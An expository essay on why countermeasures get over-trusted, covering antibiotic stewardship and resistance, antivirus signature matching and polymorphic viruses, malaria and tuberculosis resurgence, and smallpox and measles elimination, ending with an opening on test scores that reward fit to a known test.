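Few new antibacterial drugs are on the way. According to WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance*, 90 antibacterial agents were in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Only 15 counted as innovative, and only 5 worked against at least one of the bacteria that WHO ranks as critical. Regulators had approved 17 new drugs against priority bacteria since July 2017, but only two belonged to a new chemical class, and bacteria that resist one drug often resist others in the same class.

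Four agents had won approval since the 2023 count and developers had withdrawn ten, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 90 percent of the companies doing preclinical work, so a single failed trial or funding round can end a programme.

### Whether using less brings the drugs back

Because replacements are scarce, hospitals and governments try to keep existing antibiotics working through organised efforts to limit and improve their use, known as antibiotic stewardship. Giamarellou and colleagues describe two main methods in hospitals. Either doctors need a specialist's approval before prescribing certain drugs, or specialists review prescriptions afterwards and suggest changes. In one version of the second method, a physician and a pharmacist visited the wards every day to discuss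 prescriptions face to face, which cut antibiotic use by 23 percent.

Stewardship is another countermeasure that people can trust too much. Prescriptions are easy to count, so a programme may look successful because doctors write fewer of them, even if resistance stays the same. Restricting one drug can also lead doctors to prescribe more of another, which Giamarellou and colleagues call "squeezing the balloon".

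British doctors wrote about 3 million prescriptions for sulfonamides in 1991 and 77,000 in 1999. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, reports that resistance in *E. coli* did not fall and was still high in 2004. A Swedish county cut its use of another drug, trimethoprim, by about 85 percent for two years. Resistance fell slightly there, while it rose slightly in a neighbouring county that made no such cut.

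On farms, the results have been much better. In the spring of 2017, China banned colistin, a last-resort drug for humans that farmers commonly gave to pigs. The share of *E. coli* from pigs that was resistant to colistin fell from nearly 50 percent in 2015 to under 5 percent in 2018. The ban can't explain the whole drop, because resistance was already falling between 2015 and 2016, for reasons Pennings calls unclear. The decline followed the ban more clearly in Denmark, which banned the drug avoparcin in farm animals in 1995. About 75 percent of the samples of one gut bacterium from chickens were resistant at the start, 40 percent a year later and 20 percent the year after that. The share settled between 0 and 5 percent.

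A likely reason for the difference is fitness cost, meaning how much more slowly resistant bacteria multiply or spread than susceptible ones when nobody uses the drug. For example, making an enzyme that destroys penicillin takes energy. If resistance slows bacteria in this way, susceptible bacteria gradually outcompete the resistant ones once treatment stops. Without that disadvantage, there is no reason for the resistant share to fall.

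In the worked example, suppose treatment stops at cycle 12, when 79 percent of infections are resistant, and resistant infections keep growing by 20 percent per cycle. If susceptible infections grow at the same rate, the resistant share stays at 79 percent. If they grow by 25 percent per cycle, the share takes about 144 cycles to fall to 1 percent, and if they grow by 50 percent, it takes about 26. Even when susceptible infections grow much faster than resistant ones, resistance takes longer to reverse than the 12 cycles it took to develop.

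Pennings does not claim that fitness cost fully explains the British case. Farmers and vets may have kept using sulfonamides, and the resistance gene may be on the same plasmid as genes for resistance to other drugs, so that those drugs keep selecting for it. Bacteria can also acquire mutations that remove the fitness cost. Colistin and avoparcin were banned on farms, while Britain cut prescriptions for people, so the cases differ in more than the biology of the bacteria.

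Prescription cuts have worked elsewhere. Finland roughly halved its use of macrolide antibiotics in the early 1990s, and resistance in a common throat bacterium fell from 19 percent in 1993 to 8.6 percent in 1996. Pennings compared European countries between 2011 and 2021 and found that resistance to quinolones, another group of antibiotics, fell in 15 of the 16 countries that prescribed less of them and rose in all three that prescribed more. This comparison is better evidence than any single success because it includes countries where use went up.

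Still, Pennings set out to collect success stories, and she warns that the published record is probably biased. When a hospital cuts prescriptions and resistance doesn't fall, it may never publish the result, or even notice it. Her review shows that resistance can fall, but not how often it does. Some successes also came from measures other than using fewer drugs. American veterans' hospitals reduced the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to methicillin from 57.7 to 44.6 percent between 2007 and 2019 with better surveillance, isolation and hand washing. New York City reduced drug-resistant tuberculosis partly by making sure patients took all their pills.

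One in six laboratory-confirmed infections worldwide in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose to more than 40 percent of the antibiotics that WHO monitored. More than 40 percent of *E. coli* and more than 55 percent of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, now resist the first-choice drugs for serious infections. These numbers are uncertain because 48 percent of countries reported no data for 2023, and about half of the countries that reported data lacked reliable systems.

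The European Union aims to cut bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resist carbapenems, a group of reserve antibiotics, by 5 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. By 2025 they had risen by an estimated 72 percent, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). *E. coli* infections that resist another important group of drugs rose by more than 16 percent, while the target was a 10 percent fall. The Union met its target for methicillin-resistant staphylococci, but *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that these infections also increased between 2024 and 2025.

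This is not a fair test of stewardship, because Europeans did not cut their antibiotic use by much, if at all. The European Union aimed to cut human use by 20 percent, but *Comparative Trends in Human and Veterinary Antimicrobial Consumption in the European Union* reports that use in 2024 was 2 percent above its 2019 level. Giske and colleagues report some progress in the 2025 data.

Governments may be more likely to put too much trust in their plans for dealing with resistance than in the methods. By 2026, 173 countries had a plan, up from 79 in 2017, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Only 22 percent of countries said they had both the necessary money and a fully implemented plan, and only 36 percent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list. Without such tests, doctors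 have to guess which drug will work, and governments can't tell whether using fewer antibiotics is reducing resistance.

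## Antivirus signatures and attackers who change their programs

People who write malicious software can find out how a defence works and change their programs to get past it, whereas bacteria become resistant to a drug without anyone intending it. Antivirus companies have faced these attackers since the late 1980s, and their first method was to recognise programs that researchers had already seen.

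### How signature matching works

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* that the earliest file-infecting viruses were easy to find because they made identical copies. A researcher who received a new virus looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes (the small units in which computers store programs) that was unique to the virus and present in every copy. The antivirus program searched a computer's files for every signature on its list and reported an infection if it found one.

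A long signature rarely turns up in a harmless program by accident. In 1990 a typical one had 16 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values. If programs were random strings of bytes, the chance of finding a given signature somewhere on a 40-megabyte disk would be about:

$$4.2 \times 10^{7} \times 256^{-16} \approx 10^{-31}$$

Real programs are less varied than this, because many contain the same standard routines. Virus Bulletin (1990), a magazine that published signatures, had to replace the one for the Joshi virus because it caused too many false alarms. But such mistakes are easy to correct by choosing a different sequence.

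New viruses are a bigger problem. If no researcher has seen a virus, the list has no signature for it, and the scanner reports the infected file as clean. The user can't tell this report from a correct one. Companies also had to keep extending their lists. There were about 150 viruses at the end of 1990, according to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, and Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 for the DOS operating system alone by November 1996.

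### Programs that vary their own code

Virus writers realised that scanners relied on every copy of a virus being identical, so some began to scramble most of the virus differently in each copy. The short routine that unscrambled the rest had to stay readable, so antivirus companies took their signatures from it. These signatures were shorter and caused more false alarms.

In 1990 Virus Bulletin described a virus called 1260 as the first in which no part of the code stayed the same from one copy to the next. Polymorphic viruses like this one write a new unscrambling routine for each infection. According to Nachenberg, the more complex ones could produce billions of billions of billions of routines, far too many to list. At first researchers wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus, which was slow and again raised the number of false alarms.

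In the mid-1990s several companies found a better method, called emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. A polymorphic virus has to unscramble itself before it can spread, and an ordinary signature then matches it. Nachenberg, who worked for the antivirus company Symantec, reported that researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. But it is hard to know when to stop emulating a file. Emulating every file for five minutes would catch almost all of these viruses, but few users would put up with such a slow scanner.

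### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses as a doctoral student, argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can always tell viruses from other programs.

Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". An opponent then writes a program P that contains a copy of D and works like this:

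1. P runs D on P's own code.
2. If the answer is "virus", P stops without infecting anything.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", P infects another program.

If D classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. Assuming D is perfect leads to a contradiction, so no perfect detector can exist.

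David Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can work out whether any given program will eventually stop. One can take any program, redirect its changes to temporary files so that it can't infect anything itself, and add an infection routine at the end. The combined program is a virus if and only if the original one stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore do what Turing proved impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost any other behaviour one might want to detect, so a different definition of "virus" would not help.

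The result only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector could still be right about nearly all the programs that people run. It could also catch every virus by flagging every file, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Companies have to balance missed viruses against false alarms. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) himself suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to catch many viruses.

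Cohen and David Evans seem to disagree about detectors that watch what a program does. Cohen held that these detectors face the same limit, while Evans sees no theoretical reason they couldn't be perfect. I think the two researchers have different tasks in mind.

Cohen asks if anyone can predict, from a program and its input, whether the program will misbehave. Evans describes software that watches a program run and steps in when it tries something forbidden. This software doesn't have to predict anything, but someone has to define what is forbidden without blocking useful programs, which also change files. Under Cohen's definition, even a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

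Cohen also pointed out that for any detection scheme, some virus can get around it. This has mattered more in practice than the proof, which relies on a contrived program, P. Scanners missed real viruses mostly because nobody had added them to the signature list yet.

### Who treated signatures as sufficient

There is good evidence that companies oversold antivirus software, but little evidence that anyone cut other protection because of it.

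When Symantec launched Norton Anti-Virus in September 1990, it said in press releases that the product, together with its Macintosh counterpart, would provide "the total data security strategy". Symantec invited visitors at a London exhibition to have their disks checked and guaranteed "virus free". The technical editor of a computer magazine brought files infected with 11 well-known viruses, and the program passed all of them as clean. Virus Bulletin, which reported the test, had advisers from competing companies, but an independent witness was present. The failure is better evidence of a poor product than of a weakness in signatures, since signatures for all 11 viruses had been available for months.

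In the same issue, Peter Lammer was already warning that searching for known viruses was not a good long-term approach. He recommended checking for changes to any program on the computer, whatever had caused them.

Home users may have been more trusting. In 2004 the internet provider America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance, a nonprofit backed by government and industry, surveyed 326 adults and then sent experts to examine their computers. CBS News reported in *Home Internet Security Is Woeful* that 77 percent had said they were safe from online threats. Two-thirds had antivirus software that hadn't been updated for at least a week, and two-thirds had no firewall, which blocks unwanted network connections. ClickZ's *Online Safety* adds that 85 percent had an antivirus program and 73 percent felt safe from viruses. About 19 percent had an active virus, and this fell to 12 percent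 in a follow-up study the next year, according to The Register (2005).

These people were overconfident, but the survey doesn't show that antivirus software made them so. Many may never have heard of firewalls, in which case they can't have given them up. One participant did complain that she had been misled into thinking her antivirus and firewall programs covered every online threat.

The US government's EINSTEIN system looks like a stronger case. It monitors federal agencies' network traffic and is not antivirus software, but it also relied on signatures. It had cost $1.2 billion by 2014, according to FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked it against 489 known vulnerabilities in five common applications. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) reports that the signatures gave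 at least some coverage for 29 of them, about 6 percent. Coverage was much better for 12 advanced threats, reasonable for eight and partial for four. The department in charge had no measure of how accurate or effective the system was.

Even so, officials told GAO that EINSTEIN was one tool among many and that each agency remained responsible for its own security. The Washington Times (2016) carried a defence of the system as "not a silver bullet". People tend to say such things after a critical audit, so these statements are weak evidence of what they believed earlier. But GAO did not report that any agency had dropped other defences because of EINSTEIN. Some agencies without strong detection of their own did rely on it more heavily, which is the closest this case comes to declaring victory too early.

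Cohen's experience shows that success is not the only reason people stop looking for security flaws. In each of five experiments on a shared computer system, his virus gained full control in under an hour. The administrators then banned further security experiments, a decision Cohen attributed to fear. The ban covered planned tracking that could have helped them spot viruses.

### The claim that antivirus was dead

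In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it caught about 45 percent of attacks. Rolfes (2014) noted in *R.I.P. traditional anti-virus software* that this meant about 55 percent got through.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Dye counted as an attack. The same week, RedSocks, a Dutch malware detection company, reported that antivirus programs had missed more than 25 percent of malicious files in the first three months of the year. Both numbers could be right, because many attacks may use the same file and some use no malicious file. Both companies stood to gain from showing that antivirus software was not enough.

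Symantec's interest was unusual because antivirus products still brought in more than 40 percent of its revenue. But that revenue was falling, and Dye also said the company did not think of antivirus as "a moneymaker in any way". *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) reports that Symantec then announced two new premium services for businesses, including one to detect breaches. The research firm Gartner had forecast that rapid detection and response would take 60 percent of companies' information security budgets by 2020, up from less than 10 percent in 2013. SiliconANGLE's *Symantec* points out that the company was still advertising Norton as "secure and reliable".

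Dye soon told Hackett that he had meant antivirus alone was not enough. The journalist Brian Krebs had made much the same point in his reply to the original interview. Krebs on Security (2014) explained that criminals test malicious programs against antivirus products and keep altering them until none of the products detects them. Antivirus software will often miss such a program in the first 12 to 24 hours after its release. Krebs still considered antivirus useful as one layer of protection, partly because not every criminal does this.

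The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Is Antivirus Dead?* (2014) that antivirus still stops random, unsophisticated attacks, the "background radiation" of the internet. A 2009 essay with the same title called antivirus software "neither necessary nor sufficient for security, but it's still a good idea". The software was cheap, easy to use and effective against many threats, so there was little reason to give it up.

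### Useful and sufficient protection

A scanner is useful if it reduces the number of successful attacks by enough to justify its cost. Whether it is sufficient depends on how much damage a single success can do and how many attacks there are. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a year, and the scanner has the same independent chance of stopping each one:

| Chance of stopping each attack | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one success |
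|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Even the scanner in the top row prevents 45 attacks, which could easily justify its price. But if one intruder can copy the whole customer database, the company needs other protection even with the scanner in the middle row.

Antivirus companies added other methods to signatures. Behavioural detection looks for suspicious actions, such as a program suddenly changing hundreds of documents. Reputation systems rate a file by where it came from and how many other computers have it. By 2014 consumer products also included firewalls and sandboxes, which run programs in isolation (SiliconANGLE, 2014). Businesses bought monitoring to find intruders already inside their networks, and some planted false information there as bait. Backups let them recover when the other defences failed.

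These methods have their own drawbacks. Schneier noted in 2009 that allowing only approved programs to run would improve security. He also noted that many users would dismiss the warnings and that company IT departments often didn't know what software their staff used. Behavioural detection can block legitimate programs, and a reputation system has little information about a newly released program, even if it is harmless.

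Antivirus products in 2025 and 2026 generally combine these methods and keep signatures as a quick check for known malware. They often also use machine-learning models to classify unfamiliar files. Measured detection rates depend on which attacks a tester chooses, so no single rate describes how well the products work. Intruders who log in with a stolen password may leave no malicious file for a scanner to find.

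### Blind and deliberate change

Copying errors can change computer viruses, just as they change bacteria, and Virus Bulletin reported two versions of the Cascade virus that had arisen this way. But this is rare, and a random change usually leaves a virus unable to spread. The magazine advised companies to store at least two signatures for each virus, so that one random error would be unlikely to defeat both. This protects well against accidents, but a virus writer who knows both signatures can change the code that each one matches.

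An attacker who can test programs in private can also exploit each scanner failure far more widely. If a scanner catches 99 percent of new variants, and each variant has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find one that works. The attacker can then send that variant to every customer who uses the scanner. The 99 percent figure would be accurate across all the variants the attacker made, but nearly irrelevant to customers who receive only the one the scanner misses.

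Doctors can see drug resistance rising when laboratories test samples. Attackers can discard failed versions of their programs before anyone else sees them, so the first sign of trouble for antivirus makers may be a successful attack.

Cohen thought it would help if users had different defences, since a virus that defeated one might fail against another. Krebs's account suggests a limit to this, because criminals can test a program against many antivirus products before they release it. The products may then all miss the same program, even if they rarely make the same mistakes on older ones. A company's own network monitoring and offline backups are harder to test against in advance, because an attacker can't buy a copy of them.

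Defenders have one advantage over doctors in that they can deter or catch their opponents. In 1990 New York State Police caught a high school student who had written four Macintosh viruses. Mark Anbinder, a computer specialist at a private company, had identified the student, who confessed and agreed to hand over the source code of all four viruses.

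## Malaria, tuberculosis and smallpox after the first successes

Malaria has come back more often because people stopped using a countermeasure that worked than because it got past one still in use, as resistant bacteria and rewritten computer viruses do. Epidemiologists use "resurgence" to mean a sustained rise in a disease after control measures had suppressed it.

### Why a suppressed disease comes back

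Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person. How fast it spreads depends on local conditions such as climate, mosquito species and housing quality. Epidemiologists summarize these conditions in the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is the average number of people one case would infect if everyone else could catch the disease and nobody tried to stop it.

In the simplest model, people who recover can catch the disease again straight away. If a share *p* of the population already has it, each case infects $R_0(1-p)$ others. The disease stops growing or shrinking when each case exactly replaces itself, which happens at:

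$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

If $R_0$ is 2, half the population has the disease. Suppose that spraying houses with insecticide blocks 60 percent of transmission. Each case then leads to at most 0.8 new ones, and the disease dwindles. If the spraying stops, the disease spreads again until half the population has it.

The formula doesn't include the number of cases on the day spraying stops. That number affects only how long the disease takes to return, and the return is quick. In this example, spraying takes about 31 rounds of transmission to cut infections in a large district from 10,000 to 10. Without spraying, infections return to 10,000 in about 10 rounds.

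A low case count therefore shows that the spraying works, but gives little evidence about whether the district can do without it. A lasting fall in $R_0$ itself would be better evidence. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* notes that resurgence is not inevitable if a country has made lasting progress against its mosquitoes or greatly improved access to treatment, and maintains these gains. It also describes partial immunity, which the simple model leaves out. People in malarial areas build up this immunity slowly through repeated infection, so years of good protection can leave them more vulnerable when that protection ends.

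Uganda came close to running the experiment. Malaria returned quickly after a successful programme there stopped spraying, and spraying worked again once it resumed.

### What the malaria review found

The most thorough study of malaria resurgence is the review by Cohen and colleagues. In August 2011 they searched medical databases and WHO's libraries for articles that mentioned malaria together with words such as "resurgence" or "re-emerging", and followed up the references. This gave them 927 separate records, of which they assessed 393 more closely and kept 208. They counted an increase as a resurgence only if it lasted more than one year or season and happened where control measures had previously reduced malaria.

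The review found 75 malaria resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers then sorted every suggested cause into categories. For 68 of the 75 events (91 percent), at least one article partly blamed a weakened control programme. Articles also cited conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, for 44 events (59 percent), and technical problems, mainly resistance to drugs or insecticides, for 24 (32 percent). The categories overlap because most events had several suggested causes.

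The 91 percent figure is a tally of opinions, and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on in-depth analysis. Weakened programmes were still the most common cause among those 45, with 27, followed by conditions favouring transmission with 15 and technical problems with 3. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a writer who works for a national malaria programme may be reluctant to blame it.

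A bigger limitation is that the review searched only for resurgences. Some programmes must have weakened without malaria returning, and nobody knows how many, so the review can't show how likely malaria is to return after a programme is cut, or how often success lasted.

It was clearly possible to eliminate malaria, meaning to stop local transmission altogether, and to keep it from returning. Other researchers had listed 50 programmes that eliminated it, and only four of these appear among the resurgences. The list may leave out countries where malaria soon returned, but it includes places such as Taiwan, where conditions strongly favoured the disease.

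### Why malaria programmes weakened

Sri Lanka is the clearest case of disease control being cut because it had worked. Spraying helped bring malaria down from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. Under WHO's eradication plan, countries were to end spraying where transmission seemed to have stopped, and rely on finding and treating the remaining cases. Sri Lanka did so in 1964, but its surveillance had weakened and people were moving to mine and farm. By 1969 it had 538,000 cases.

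This seems to meet all four conditions for a premature declaration of victory. Malaria researchers already understood in the 1950s why transmission recovers, and WHO's plan required good surveillance before spraying ended. According to the review, some countries stopped spraying without it.

The malaria programmes in Thailand and Swaziland also lost support after doing well. Foreign aid for Thailand's programme ended in 1970, a year after the share of blood samples containing parasites had fallen to 1.7 percent. Within six years the share had risen to 8 percent. Swaziland's programme shrank to seven people because malaria no longer seemed a problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. The staff cuts were probably not the only cause, because sugar plantations had also brought in workers from Mozambique, many of them possibly infected.

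Unlike the others, Mauritius had been officially certified free of malaria. The authorities then stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and malaria returned after a natural disaster. Observers blamed laxness rather than a lack of money.

India's resurgence was much larger than these and looks quite different. The United States had supplied the insecticide DDT for a campaign that cut malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the American commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough, and fell more than 30 percent short in 1965–66. It would have run short whether or not anyone thought malaria was beaten. By 1976 it had 6 million cases. Many mosquitoes were resistant to DDT, but it still partly worked and other insecticides were available, so the review does not treat resistance as a main cause of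 the resurgence.

War and politics ended other malaria programmes. Bangladesh had fewer than 100,000 reported cases in 1969, and about three times as many a few years after its war of independence. In Ethiopia, donors withdrew after the military took power in 1974, and the number of houses sprayed fell from 117,040 that year to 8,139 in 1985. Zanzibar's president stopped a successful spraying programme in the late 1960s. His stated reason was a false belief that Africans were "malaria-proof", not that the programme had succeeded.

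Funding shortages were the most common explanation in the review, ahead of complacency and poor management. Funding shortages and complacency can be hard to separate, however. Donors who say they have no money for malaria have usually funded something else instead, and spending on a disease is easy to cut when people no longer see it.

### Tuberculosis in the United States

American officials also cut tuberculosis control after years of success, but their reasons are harder to determine. Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Many infected people carry the bacteria for years without becoming ill. Treatment takes months, and patients who stop early can stay infectious and develop resistant strains.

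The United States had 84,304 tuberculosis cases in 1953 (Cole, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020, *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program*). *The Continued Threat of Tuberculosis* (Navin, McNabb and Crawford, 2002) reports that the rate then fell by an average of 5.8 percent a year until 1984. From 1961 the federal government gave states grants reserved for tuberculosis control, but none of this money was available after 1972.

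The National Academies' *Mobilizing for Elimination* blames complacency among policy makers, who had got used to seeing cases fall every year. But it also says that the grants ended when the government merged its separate public health grants into block grants, which give states more choice over how to spend the money. That reform covered much more than tuberculosis and might well have happened even without complacency. Complacency probably mattered more afterward, and by the late 1970s neither the states nor the federal government reserved much money for the disease.

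The annual decline in new tuberculosis cases slowed from 8.2 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1980 and 3.2 percent in 1982. Anyone who checked only whether cases were still falling would have missed this warning. The American Lung Association noticed it, and after years of lobbying it persuaded Congress to restore dedicated funding in 1982. The first payment was $1 million, or about $36 for each of the 27,412 cases reported the year before.

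Tuberculosis cases in the United States rose from 22,201 in 1985 to 26,673 in 1992. In *Tuberculosis Morbidity*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, estimated that about 51,700 more people fell ill over those eight years than would have if the earlier decline had continued.

### How much HIV, homelessness and immigration explain

Funding cuts coincided with the HIV epidemic, and HIV makes a dormant tuberculosis infection much more likely to turn into disease. *National Trends in the Concurrence of Tuberculosis and Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (Burwen, 1995) describes how health departments matched their lists of tuberculosis and AIDS patients. People on both lists accounted for 30 percent of the excess tuberculosis cases between 1985 and 1990. This is a minimum, since it leaves out HIV-positive patients without an AIDS diagnosis and anyone they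 infected. Another estimate of HIV's share is half or more.

The share of the rise in tuberculosis linked to immigration depends heavily on the baseline. People born abroad accounted for 60 percent of the increase between 1986 and 1992, according to *Epidemiology of Tuberculosis in the United States, 1985 Through 1992* (Cantwell, 1994). But this uses the 1986 level as the baseline, although cases should have kept falling after that year. Measured against a continued decline of 5.8 percent a year in both groups, CDC's counts imply about 6,800 excess cases in 1992 among people born in the United States and 3,800 among people born elsewhere. By this rough calculation, almost two-thirds of the excess was among the US-born.

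Cantwell also found 36 percent more cases among children under five. Children that young can't have been carrying an infection for decades, so the bacteria must have been spreading more.

New York City was hit hardest. Its cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, and the rise started before doctors had identified AIDS. Hayward and Coker (2000), in *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London*, report that 38 percent of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis early in the epidemic were known to have HIV, and that homeless people made up to a quarter of the city's cases by 1992. The city had also lost government funding in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Impact of Economic Crises on Communicable Disease Transmission and Control* describes how the city closed health centres during a fiscal crisis, which disrupted screening and follow-up. In 1989, 40 percent of patients did not finish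 treatment.

The city was slow to understand what was happening because it did not routinely collect data on drug resistance, HIV or whether patients completed treatment. Many wrongly assumed that tuberculosis was an immigrant problem. Officials recognised the need to act in 1987 but had no clear plan until 1992.

New York then hired health workers to watch patients take their pills, an approach called directly observed therapy. The programme grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300, and the city improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and jails. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995) reports that cases fell by 21 percent in two years. They fell by more than 20 percent even among homeless people and people with HIV, but rose among elderly and foreign-born people, whose illness more often comes from an old infection. Caylà and Orcau (2011) report in *Control of tuberculosis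 in large cities in developed countries* that the city's cases fell from 3,811 in 1992 to 895 in 2008.

HIV and homelessness had not gone away by 1994, but better treatment brought cases down among people with HIV and homeless people. I find this the best evidence that weak control mattered. It also suggests that dividing the blame into percentages is a mistake, because HIV made more people ill and a working programme could have treated many of them before they infected anyone else. Still, the recovery doesn't prove that the old programme would have prevented the epidemic, because New York spent far more in the 1990s than it had saved. By 1995 the epidemic had cost over $1 billion.

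The national cuts only partly fit the definition of declaring victory too early. Success made it easier to spend the money elsewhere, but the cuts also happened because federal grants were being reformed generally and New York had run out of money. A later decision in Chicago fits the definition better. In 2011, with tuberculosis at a record low, the city considered closing its own clinics. Fletcher, Jones and Shah (2016), in *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*, compared patients by who had treated them. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that patients of purely private providers took 30 days longer to stop testing positive than patients of city clinics. Patients at community clinics that received city money and worked closely with the city's experts did about as well as patients at the city's own clinics. So Chicago could safely hand over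 treatment if it kept paying for part of it and stayed involved.

### Why the smallpox declaration held

After smallpox was eradicated, governments ended almost all their work against it, including public vaccination. Within a generation, most of the world had no immunity to a virus that had killed about three in ten of the people who caught its main form. This increased people's vulnerability far more than ending spraying in Sri Lanka did, but the decision was still sound because the evidence behind it was much better.

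The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. WHO waited to announce success because its rules required at least two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one. Hidden outbreaks had sometimes continued for months after an area's apparent last case, so two years left a generous margin.

During the wait, health workers went from house to house with pictures of the rash, offered rewards for reporting a case and sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories. They also checked young children's faces for pockmarks. Smallpox often leaves permanent scars, so pockmarks on a child born after the supposed last case would have revealed a missed outbreak.

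International commissions then visited the countries at greatest risk and checked the records and the searches for themselves. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states accepted its conclusion in May 1980. The two years of searching covered the whole world, so no infected traveller could bring the disease back.

The one exception during the wait was in 1978, when Janet Parker, a photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the virus from a smallpox laboratory below her workplace and died. Governments later reduced the known stocks to two sites, in the United States and Russia, and WHO kept a reserve of vaccine and continued to investigate rumours of new cases. Stopping vaccination also left more people unprotected against mpox, a related disease that has since spread more widely.

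Some of the difference from malaria was biological, and some of it was in how the programmes decided when to stop:

| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Directly between people, with no animal host | Through mosquitoes, which are still there after the last case |
| How easy it is to find | Nearly every infectious person had a distinctive rash | Some carriers have no symptoms, and the fever looks like other illnesses |
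| Immunity after infection | Usually lifelong | Partial, and it fades |
| Main countermeasure | A vaccine that protected for years after one dose | Spraying that teams had to repeat |
| Response to the last cases | Trace and vaccinate everyone around each patient | Find and treat patients, often with weak surveillance |
| When the main effort could end | In most countries, once smallpox was gone from the region or the world | Area by area, once local transmission seemed to have stopped |

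In the formula above, a disease returns to its old level from any starting point except zero. Biology matters most in determining whether zero lasts. Smallpox could reach zero everywhere, but a country that eliminates malaria still has neighbours with the disease and mosquitoes that can spread it. South Korea's malaria returned 14 years after elimination, probably because infected mosquitoes crossed the border from North Korea.

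Sri Lanka stopped spraying while it still had local malaria cases and too little surveillance to catch them, so better procedure could have helped. But malaria returned to Mauritius even though the country had passed its certification. Certification can only establish that transmission has stopped, so a country has to keep watching for the disease's return.

### Measles returns to North America

Like smallpox, measles has no animal host and leaves lasting immunity, but it spreads more easily and still circulates in much of the world. A country can therefore eliminate measles, meaning that it stops continuous local transmission, but it has to keep vaccinating.

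The United States eliminated measles in 2000 but lost its elimination status in November 2026, together with Mexico and Bolivia. An expert commission had found that the same strain had circulated continuously in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Canada had lost its status a year earlier, and the Americas lost their regional status with it, according to PAHO's *Measles in the Americas* (2026). 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports that Canada has since stopped the outbreak responsible, and that the region has had 58,213 cases and 82 deaths.

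PAHO recommends that at least 95 percent of people in every community have both doses of the measles vaccine. Among American children starting school, coverage has fallen to 92.4 percent, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). Two doses protect about 97 percent of the people who get them, so about 8 percent of people are unprotected at 95 percent coverage and more than 10 percent at 92.4 percent, an increase of roughly a third. The unprotected share is much higher in places where unvaccinated families live close together.

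In 2012 Cohen and colleagues held up vaccination against measles and similar diseases as an example for malaria programmes, because coverage had stayed high even where people no longer saw the diseases. They also warned that parents who no longer saw the threat might choose not to vaccinate. The fall in coverage is consistent with that warning, but people also refuse vaccines because they distrust them, and some have trouble getting them. Calling this a premature declaration of victory would require evidence that governments cut vaccination or outbreak control because they thought measles was finished. The 2000 declaration was correct at the time, and the rule that a country loses its elimination status after 12 months of transmission made the failure public.

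## Crash tests and machine-learning defences built to pass a known test

Health officials can tell that a disease has returned by counting patients. Designers of cars and AI systems want to find failures before anyone gets hurt, so they rely on tests. But once designers know what a test contains, they design their systems to pass it, and scores can rise faster than safety does.

### Real safety and fit to the test

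A test score has two parts:

$$\text{score} = s + f$$

The test score has two parts. The first, *s*, is real safety, which would also help in crashes or attacks that differ from the test. The second, *f*, is fit, the points that depend on the details of this particular test. Suppose a car scores 50 before its maker knows about the test, all of it real safety. After two years of work it scores 90, and of the 40 extra points, 25 are real safety and 15 are fit. The car is much safer, but anyone who goes by the score will overestimate the improvement in safety by 60 percent.

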